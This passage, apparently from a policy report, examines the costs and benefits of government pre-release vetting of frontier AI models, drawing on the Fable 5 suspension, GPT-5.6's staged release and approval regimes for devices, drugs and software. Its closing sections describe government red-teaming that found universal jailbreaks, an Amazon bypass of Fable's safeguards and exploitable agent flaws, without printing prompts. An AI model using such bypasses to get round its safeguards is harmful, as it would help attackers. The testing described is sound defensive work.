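Users lose from a delay too, since people usually value a product at more than its price. If customers get $2 of value for every $1 they pay, the 30-day wait costs them $0.4 billion, on top of the developer's $0.4 billion. Including the users' loss would raise the total in the earlier break-even test from $0.5 billion to about $0.8 billion. The review would then be worth its cost only if the chance of a serious fault were above 2.7%, instead of 1.7%.

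Some customers might also switch to a competitor during the wait and not return. If they accounted for 1% of the developer's existing revenue, it would lose $0.5 billion a year, more than the deferred sales. The risk is smaller if the main competitors face the same review, but foreign and exempt companies could still gain customers.

The cost of a delay is hardest to estimate for people who defend computer networks. Software companies sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn Firefox fixes like these into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Attackers can already use that model, so delaying a better defensive tool by a month could be expensive.

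### The order that took Fable offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

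At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology useful to an adversary's military intelligence.

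Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer of both models. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic described Fable as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure probably includes everyone who could have used it, since it had been out for only three days.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that even its small Haiku 4.5 could produce the exploit code. If this is right, taking Fable away did little to hinder attackers, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching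 that conclusion.

The government has said much less. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that CAISI handled such assessments and that this type of order did not need review by other departments.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what tests the department had relied on, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and who could restore access and by what criteria. Londoño wants Congress to fill gaps like these.

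Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos first. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes a letter of 26 June that let certain trusted partners use the model again. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) puts their number at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Its customers had been without it for more than 18 days, after three days of use.

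Lutnick said the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials.

The main known change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. This made Fable less useful to programmers, who had already complained that its safeguards were too broad. The gain in safety was probably small if weaker models could already do the same things.

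Anthropic promised to make the classifier more accurate over the following weeks. A law that required a new review whenever a developer relaxed a safeguard could have delayed those corrections and kept Fable less useful for longer.

The order came after release, so the episode shows the harm done by an unpredictable stop, not by a scheduled review. Customers lost a product they had started using, and nobody could tell them when it would return. During a scheduled review, they would have kept using the previous model and known roughly how long they would have to wait.

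A scheduled review might not have prevented the stop either. Government testers had already examined Fable's safeguards before launch, and officials apparently learned of the Amazon report only afterwards. A vetting law would protect customers from another stop only if it also limited when the government could withdraw a model that had passed review.

### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's case later that month was closer to a scheduled review, because the government intervened before the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, for cyber policy and for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like"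 capability and that officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reported that the administration also wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile users could get the model.

OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June with around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. It sent the government the names of proposed customers and received feedback on them (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The preview did not include ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, so ordinary subscribers had no access.

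CAISI carried out more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had then given OpenAI permission to release GPT-5.6. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), 13 days after the preview began.

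OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had just seen the government force Fable off the market. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. Londoño concludes that a company declining the tests will probably face retaliation.

Using the figures in the revenue example, a 13-day delay would defer about $0.18 billion in sales. The government may have caused a shorter delay than that. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI planned to spend two more weeks having human testers attack the model before the full launch, so the government's tests may have run alongside work that OpenAI wanted to do anyway. Without the government's tests, though, OpenAI might have launched first and continued its own tests afterwards.

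The wait also delayed two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. A business spending $1 million a month on GPT-5.5 could have saved about $217,000 by switching 13 days earlier. A review could reduce this cost by clearing the cheaper versions first. Reviewers would still have had some reason to examine Terra and Luna, because OpenAI reported strong improvements in the cyber abilities of all three models.

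OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the default because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The company did not name the preview customers, so outsiders can't tell how many defenders got early access.

### How far behind foreign rivals are

Sacks's argument that "every month counts" against China depends on the size of America's lead. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a recent estimate of six and a half months. In April 2026, CAISI put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months for the best open-weight models from any country in the first part of 2026.

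Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the gap, then three to six months, could widen to as much as nine. The reasons include American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training models on the answers of better ones.

Estimates also depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, possibly because developers can prepare their models for tests whose questions they have seen. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the difference in performance at about 3% in October. But a small difference in scores can represent many months of work.

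How far America appears to lead in AI depends on the test. After Moonshot's Kimi K3 won a comparison of front-end coding in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the lead as gone. A week later, British and American government testers published much weaker results for hacking in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target software in any of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

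UK AISI's July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. By October, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months.

If the lead is seven months, a fixed 60-day wait would cut it to about five months for products on sale, where it would stay. If the lead is four months, the same wait would halve it. A review that slowed progress would reduce the lead much more. In the example where work stops during each 30-day wait, American models would be 219 days behind schedule after three years, slightly more than the seven-month lead. The foreign-competition argument is therefore strong against rules that stop developers from learning, such as repeat reviews of small updates, and weaker against a short review of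 major models.

Even a fixed wait might shorten America's lead over China by less than the length of the wait. Chinese developers that rely on distillation can't copy an American model until they can use it, so holding it back would delay them too. The US government would also have access to the model during the review, so the wait need not weaken the government's cyber defences.

America's lead over China depends on computing power as well as release dates. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and Chinese developers rely heavily on American chips. Tighter chip controls could therefore extend the lead by more than a short review would reduce it.

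In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the US would need to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. This is a fair criticism of the case against slowing down, because an argument that applies to a lead of any size can't be used to judge which delays are safe. Qian also thinks many of these people overestimate China because they confuse its plentiful electricity, data and engineers with a lead in AI itself. But even Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, accepts that the US lead limits how far American companies can slow down.

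American companies could also lose foreign customers because of a delay. Levie expects government control over access to encourage other countries to develop their own AI, often from open-weight models. The Economist advises those countries to make sure their businesses can switch to models from outside the United States. The Fable order gave them a stronger reason to do so than a scheduled review would, because it specifically targeted foreigners.

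UK AISI points out that defenders can use the best closed models to strengthen their systems before criminals get similar abilities from open-weight models without safeguards. If open-weight models take six months to catch up and a 60-day review keeps a new American model from everyone, defenders lose a third of their time to prepare. If defenders get access when the review starts, they lose none of that time and also get a 60-day head start on criminals who would misuse the new model.

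## Whether approval improved or harmed quality in other products

A wait for approval is easier to justify if the review makes the product better. The clearest evidence comes from medical devices and drugs, because the FDA has loosened its rules for some products but not others, and Europe approves many of the same products differently. Some software already needs official approval, including cloud services, encryption and the programs that help fly airliners.

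### Medical devices under lighter rules

The FDA divides medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class III devices, the riskiest, generally need clinical evidence and spend an average of $75 million to get approval. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show only that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which costs an average of $24 million and delays the launch by ten months. Makers of Class I devices generally just register their facilities. The averages come from a survey of 204 companies, most of them young, so they may not hold for large manufacturers.

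Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared device types that the FDA moved to a less strictly regulated class with similar types whose class stayed the same. If patents rose equally in both groups, the comparison would show no effect from the lighter rules.

The FDA moved twelve types of medical device, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Patents and applications to sell new devices rose by 140% to 315%, and later inventors cited the new patents more often. The number of new companies entering rose by 600%, from only about one per decade for each device type to about seven. Companies with the least FDA experience increased their applications by roughly 850%, and the most experienced by about 50%. This supports Lyons's view that approval favours established companies.

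The effect on safety is less certain. Rogers found no consistent change in serious injuries, but the preferred comparison suggests a rise in hospitalisations. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* described the safety results in an earlier version as "mixed signs, somewhat noisy". Twelve device types are too few to rule out some harm.

Moving devices from Class II to Class I, which removed the need for clearance, had a smaller effect on innovation. But the price of outpatient procedures using the devices fell by 32%, and hospitalisations linked to the devices fell by 61% to 71%. The price estimate is based on only 15 device types, and it drops to about 14% when human coders, instead of a language model, match devices to procedures.

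Devices became safer when the FDA stopped checking them, which Rogers attributes to lawsuits. Manufacturers had been able to cite FDA clearance as a defence in court, and they lost that defence when the requirement ended. Large companies, which had the most to lose, improved their devices most. In 2015 the FDA deregulated another group of devices whose makers had already lost the defence, and safety did not change. The improvement therefore probably came from greater liability. This is a reason to keep developers open to lawsuits even after their AI passes review, as Amodei also proposes.

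The results apply to familiar products with good safety records, because those are the ones the FDA chose to reclassify. Rogers estimates that a move from Class III to Class II stops making devices more dangerous about 30 years after a device type first appears, and a move from Class II to Class I after 63 years. Both estimates are rough, but frontier AI is much younger than either threshold, and researchers are still discovering how it fails.

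### What extra testing did for stents

Coronary stents are small tubes that hold open narrowed arteries in the heart. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compared their sale in the United States and the European Union from 2004 to 2013. Both required evidence of safety, but the FDA also required proof that a stent worked well, usually from a large randomised trial.

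European doctors could choose from an average of 39 stents, compared with 11 in the United States, and stents sold in both markets reached Europe ten months earlier. Of the stents sold in Europe, 81% never reached the United States. But these made up only 23% of the stents that European doctors used, so many of them were products that few doctors wanted.

American doctors had better evidence about stents than European doctors did. Companies had published a trial for 85% of FDA-approved stents, and these trials averaged 1,313 patients. For stents sold only in Europe, companies had published trials for 20%, averaging 280 patients. European doctors also benefited from the American trials. While a stent was in an American trial, its use in European hospitals increased and became steadier, as if doctors were growing more confident in it. Stents outside the trials showed neither pattern. Doctors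 learned almost nothing from ordinary use, partly because nobody systematically linked each stent to the patient's outcome.

Grennan and Town then estimated how much testing would bring the greatest total benefit to patients and companies. Their estimate was 16 or 17 months more than Europe required, which was close to the American policy. More testing could have raised Europe's total benefit by 3% to 6%, but the gain was smaller when they accounted for what Europe learned from American trials.

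This is the best evidence that a check before sale can make products more useful, but the result depends on good, affordable tests. In the version of the model where high costs keep some companies out, the best amount of extra testing fell to zero when trials were either five times as expensive or only a fifth as informative. Tests of frontier AI may be closer to the less informative trials, since Carpenter and Ezell found no established indicators of catastrophic risk.

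If data from ordinary use were as informative as a trial, the extra testing before sale would also be unnecessary, and total benefit could rise by as much as 18%. AI companies that run models on their own servers can collect such data far more easily than hospitals can follow patients. They would learn a lot from it about usefulness and common errors, but less about dangerous abilities that criminals keep secret.

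The study covers one product used by specialists and does not measure how regulation affects early research. It also provides little evidence about the effect of basic safety checks, because both markets had them. The American AI bills, by contrast, would focus on testing for danger.

### The first company waits longest

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than later applicants. Fierce Biotech's *Study* estimates that the extra delay costs $6.7 million, on top of the average $94 million needed to bring such a device to market. It also says the delay deters smaller companies.

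The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* suggests a simpler reason. After dealing with the first product, regulators can publish guidance that later applicants use. An AI agency could shorten the first applicant's wait by publishing its requirements before it reviewed anything. That would be difficult for the NSA if the tests were secret.

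Delay can also discourage development by leaving a company less time to earn back its costs. Under the EU's stricter medical device rules, patents keep running while a device is assessed. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a 2026 economic model of these rules, which estimates that three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would increase development for the European market by about 13%. Frontier AI developers depend less on patents, but their models have short commercial lives.

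### Drugs that arrived late

Opponents of drug approval often cite beta blockers, which slow the heart and reduce the risk of death after a heart attack. Econlib, an economics website, says they were available in Europe in 1967 but not in the United States until 1976, mainly because the FDA feared that long-term use might cause tumours. It cites an estimate that they would have saved at least 10,000 lives a year.

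Waiting for beta blockers probably led to many deaths, but the FDA also kept Americans from a harmful one. The FDA approved one beta blocker, propranolol, in 1968, but took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. A well-known estimate of 10,000 lives lost a year to the delay was for a different beta blocker, practolol. Its maker withdrew practolol from general use in the mid-1970s because it damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal tissue.

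The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 gives better evidence on the value of speed. Under the act, drug companies began paying fees to the FDA, which promised in return to meet deadlines. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, and that at most about 56,000 were lost to unsafe drugs.

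Even the lowest estimate of the gain is more than three times the highest estimate of the loss. However, the loss estimates include only harm from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, not from drugs that stayed on sale. The fees also paid for more reviewers, so the deadlines alone might not have achieved as much.

Some estimates of the cost of drug approval are far larger. Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long* covers a report that puts the value of approving drugs one to six years faster in the trillions of dollars. Those figures are for much longer delays than the 30 or 60 days in Gottheimer's bill.

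### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The user-fee law also let researchers study what happens when officials are short of time. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two medical researchers reported that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems. The FDA found errors in their data, and Carpenter, who later wrote about AI with Ezell, published corrected figures.

According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of the other 226 drugs. A severe problem meant withdrawal or a "black box" warning, the strongest on a drug's label. These percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few misclassified cases could change the comparison considerably.

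*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) found the same pattern over a longer period. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The paper suggests that officials rushed the final steps, such as writing the label and consulting outside experts. FDA staff had complained of this in a 2003 government survey.

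In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the analysis contains errors and omits other differences between the drugs. With corrected data and additional controls, they found the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

Evidence from other countries supports the general worry about rushed approvals. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators approved nearly 19% of drugs in December, more than twice the share in an average month, although no law set a December deadline. In the United States and the EU, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs. The difference was not due to companies timing their applications for a busy month.

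Cohen and colleagues could count the drugs' side effects but not their benefits, so their findings do not prove that faster review harms patients overall. They point out that if regulators are usually too cautious, some haste could still do more good than harm.

### What this means for a 30-day AI deadline

Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA 30 days, far less than the FDA, which gets six months for priority drugs and ten for most others. If rushed officials skimp on the last steps, an AI review would probably be weakest in its choice of safeguards. A team that finished its tests on day 28 would have two days to decide what to recommend, and might ask for a crude filter that also blocked harmless requests.

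The drug evidence supports keeping a deadline but paying for enough reviewers to meet it. Cohen and colleagues also suggest giving products approved during a rush a second review before they go on sale. An AI agency could do the second review of a hosted model after launch, so customers would not have to wait, but for an open-weight model that would be too late.

### Cloud services for the US government

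Software changes much faster than drugs or stents, so software that already needs official approval is a closer comparison for AI. Cloud companies generally need authorisation under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) before federal agencies can use their services. An assessor checks hundreds of security controls, and the company must keep reporting afterwards.

The traditional route often took more than a year. In January 2024 the Government Accountability Office reported that companies and agencies had spent from tens of thousands to millions of dollars on an authorisation. Many small providers stayed out of the market, and officials often had to use older products than private businesses did.

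In March 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, announced a faster route called 20x. Companies show they are secure largely through automated checks instead of long written descriptions, and no longer need an agency to sponsor them. By that summer the GSA had also cut its final review on the older route from more than a year to about five weeks, not counting the months companies may spend preparing.

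FedRAMP also relaxed its rules for updates. Providers can make routine changes without special notice and notify agencies of moderate changes afterward, but they must give notice before a major redesign. A similar scale would make the "substantial modification" provision in Gottheimer's bill much less burdensome.

Federal approval does not guarantee security. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials, although Microsoft's government email service had FedRAMP approval. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. FedRAMP's checks may have prevented other breaches, but nobody can count them. Comparing approved services with others would not show whether the checks work, because government systems attract more determined attackers.

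### Encryption and the problem of patches

Federal agencies must use encryption modules validated under the FIPS 140 standard. A private laboratory tests the module. Officials from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian counterpart then review the results. Laboratory fees can exceed $100,000.

In early figures from NIST, testing laboratories found security flaws in 80 of the first 164 encryption modules surveyed. This is strong evidence that an outside examiner can improve reliability and safety when the product has a precise specification. An encryption program's specification determines the correct output for a given input, so a laboratory can check whether the program produces it.

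The drawback of approval is delay. Version 3.1.2 of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, came out in August 2023, but its module did not get its certificate under the current standard until March 2025, 19 months later. The project ended regular support for the 3.1 series that same month. Users could combine the certified module with newer versions of the rest of OpenSSL, which reduced the harm.

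A certificate covers a particular version, so fixing a security flaw can leave a customer with an unvalidated module. Agencies and their suppliers then have to choose between an approved product and a patched one. In January 2025 FedRAMP issued a policy allowing cloud companies to use patched versions of validated modules before the new versions had certificates. The FCC's router ban also showed the need for this kind of exception, and Gottheimer's bill would need one too.

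Approval requirements can introduce faults. In 2019 Yubico, which makes small security keys for logging in, replaced some of its FIPS-certified products. Data left over from the self-tests that the standard required had made some of the keys' random numbers easier to predict. Yubico's non-FIPS keys did not have the problem.

### Aircraft software

Aircraft makers usually show that their software is acceptable by following DO-178C, an industry standard that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises. The standard sorts software into five levels based on what would happen if it failed. Software whose failure could cause a crash must meet 71 objectives, while software with no effect on safety has none. At the strictest level, engineers must trace every requirement to the code and tests, and show that each condition in a decision can affect the result.

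Avionics consultants' estimates of how much meeting the approval standard adds to software development costs range from an increase of about a quarter to more than a doubling. The finished software is very reliable. No fatal airliner crash is known to have been caused by software approved at the strictest level failing to meet its requirements. Pilots, backup systems and lessons from earlier accidents also deserve much of the credit for this record.

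The Boeing 737 MAX shows that such a process can miss a dangerous design flaw. Its flight-control software did what Boeing had specified, but one faulty sensor could make it repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA had relied heavily on Boeing's own assessment and had not grasped how dangerous the design was. After the second crash, it grounded the aircraft for 20 months while Boeing corrected the software and the FAA reviewed the changes.

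Frontier AI lacks the detailed requirements that make DO-178C effective. Nobody can specify the correct response to every request or trace an answer to particular lines of code. Developers could apply aviation's methods more easily to the ordinary software around a model, such as the controls that shut it down or limit its access to other computers.

### Updates agreed in advance

The FDA already reviews AI that is sold as part of a medical device, for example to find tumours on scans. It had authorised 950 such devices by November 2024. Researchers reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that 60 of them had been recalled a total of 182 times, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Many recalls lead to a correction rather than removal from sale, but the early ones suggest that the review missed faults that soon appeared in use.

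A device maker normally needs a new review for a significant change to its model. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The plan lists the changes the company expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. The company can make those changes without another application as long as it follows the plan.

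Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans and wants to retrain it on images from new hospitals. The plan might require the updated model to find at least 95% of strokes in a reserved set of scans, with no more false alarms than before. The company can release the update if it passes, but the plan does not cover an update that fails or one that also detects tumours.

Such a plan could remove most of the delay from repeat reviews of AI models. In the earlier example, repeat reviews stretched ten corrections from 100 days to 400. If a plan covered nine of the ten, all ten would take 130 days. The NSA could agree in advance that a developer may improve a chatbot's writing or make it refuse fewer harmless requests, as long as the developer repeats specified hacking and weapons tests.

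A general-purpose model can change in ways its developer does not intend. For example, training it to write better programs may also make it better at hacking. A plan that lists permitted changes would therefore also need to limit the model's measured abilities, and it would be only as reliable as the tests used to measure them.

### China's filing system

China's rules are the closest existing case of vetting AI before release. The first approved chatbots, including Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened to the general public on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the rules took effect. Baidu had shown Ernie Bot in March and been testing it with invited users. The Cyberspace Administration of China had accepted filings for 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. Many of these services are specialised, so the number of frontier models is far smaller.

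The government does not publish how many applications fail or how long they take. Companies generally say approval takes several months. An employee of one company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that passing took months of guesswork and adjustment. In June 2025 the newspaper reported that a joint application by Apple and Alibaba had stalled because of trade tensions with the United States. Castro fears this kind of political use of approval.

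China's filing rule has not stopped Chinese companies from building excellent models, as Kimi K3's success in front-end coding showed. They still trail American developers, but limited access to chips is a more obvious explanation than the filing rule, and nobody can tell how good Chinese models would be without it. Developers also avoid some of the filing delay by publishing model weights before or separately from a public chatbot.

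Filing makes the approved services less useful for some purposes. Chinese chatbots often refuse to answer questions about political leaders and events such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, or they repeat the official position. To limit unnecessary refusals, the technical standard allows a model to refuse no more than 5% of a set of questions it should answer.

Training a model to follow political rules may also make it less reliable. In November 2025 CrowdStrike found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of baseline tests. The figure rose to 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected that the political training had accidentally caused the increase, but did not prove it.

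China's filings offer little protection against the dangers that concern Congress, because a model can pass the review and still be easy to misuse. In September 2025 CAISI reported that one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for comparable American models. China's waiting times are also a poor guide to how long an American review would take, because a serious test of a model's hacking ability takes longer than a list of questions and requires different experts.

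### Usefulness, reliability and safety

Approval appears to affect each sense of quality differently. A blank cell in the table means the evidence does not separate that sense from the others.

| Rule | Usefulness | Reliability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter rules for established devices | More new devices and companies | | No clear change from Class III to II, and fewer injuries from Class II to I, probably because of liability |
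| Longer stent trials | Less choice and later access, but better-informed doctors | Better evidence of how well each stent worked | |
| Faster drug review | Patients got treatments sooner | | More problems in drugs approved in a rush, though the deadline effect is disputed |
| Cloud and encryption approval | Fewer and older products | Testing found faults before sale | Testing found security flaws, but approval could delay patches |
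| Aircraft software | Higher costs and slower updates | Software very rarely departs from its requirements | Excellent record, but reviewers missed a deadly design |
| China's filing system | More refusals on political subjects | Possible side effects on code | Little protection against deliberate misuse |

Approval usually reduced usefulness by delaying products or keeping some off the market. Stents were the main exception, because their trials gave doctors useful information. A secret AI review would not provide that benefit. Approval improved reliability mostly by checking software against a precise specification, which a frontier model does not have. Its effect on safety depended on whether examiners tested for the right danger and companies could still patch their products quickly.

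## Whether government tests find dangerous faults in AI models

American and British government testers have repeatedly found ways around the safeguards on frontier models, and developers have fixed some of the reported faults within days. The testers have had much less success in showing that a repaired model is safe.

### How an evaluation works

Evaluators measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. To measure a dangerous ability, they need a version with few or no safeguards, because refusals would hide the ability. For example, they may have it attack a practice network and count the steps it completes. To test the safeguards, they try to get forbidden help from the version that customers will use. Researchers call a technique that succeeds a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works on many kinds of forbidden request, so it is usually more dangerous than a narrow one.

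The results must then be compared with a threshold. OpenAI uses its own levels, called High and Critical. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated that model High for hacking. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, was the company's first model to reach Critical. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Evaluators report the weaknesses they find to the developer and, if time allows, test again after the developer fixes them.

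Test scores can overstate or understate a model's ability. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that UK AISI's practice networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model might do worse against a well-guarded company. A model might also do better than its score suggests if the evaluators gave it poor tools or too little time.

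### Faults that testers found

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement does not report how many found a serious fault. Most of the detailed cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had reason to present their cooperation with governments favorably, although NIST also credits CAISI's work with concrete security improvements at both companies.

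In July 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The flaws could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

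CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but found these flaws in the released product. Its experts first thought attackers could not use them and discovered the danger only after further analysis. A team with a deadline might have stopped at the first conclusion.

UK AISI spent the same summer testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. The two teams met about once a week while OpenAI fixed the faults. By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

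Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a universal jailbreak that led the company to redesign its safeguards, because fixing only that technique would have left related weaknesses in place. The company does not say how long the redesign took.

When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, it needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder.

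UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. By the public launch on 9 July, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the ones UK AISI had reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

Some of the improvement seems to have lasted. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the company tried older hacking jailbreaks on Astra, they no longer produced working attacks on its benchmark. Four private testing firms found no new jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, though the company's own searches found more, which it then worked to block. OpenAI had also changed its training methods, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the government's tests.

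### What officials knew about Fable

Opponents of vetting can cite Anthropic's Fable 5 as a failure of government testing. Anthropic said in a statement on 12 June that no tester, including those from the US government and UK AISI, had found a universal jailbreak. Londoño writes that Anthropic claimed officials had assured it the model was safe, but that statement does not mention any such assurance. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government several times of the planned release and that the government had not objected.

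Two days after the launch, Amazon called officials about the jailbreak its researchers had found. At least five other companies raised concerns that night or the next morning. The two sides disagree about what followed. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without giving details of the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, said the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access. David Sacks likewise says Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware.

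Cybersecurity Dive reports that a coalition of cybersecurity experts supported Anthropic's argument that weaker models had the same problem. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

It is therefore unclear whether the government's testers missed anything important. They may never have tried Amazon's technique, or they may have considered such results too minor to stop a release. Anthropic says CAISI later tested the original and repaired safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, the Commerce Department restricted a model whose safeguards its own testing centre rated highly.

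The decision is harder to explain because, as Forkast points out, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely even though UK AISI's jailbreaks of it were potentially more severe than the one found in Fable. More testing would not have removed this inconsistency, because the government had no public rule for which findings should stop a release.

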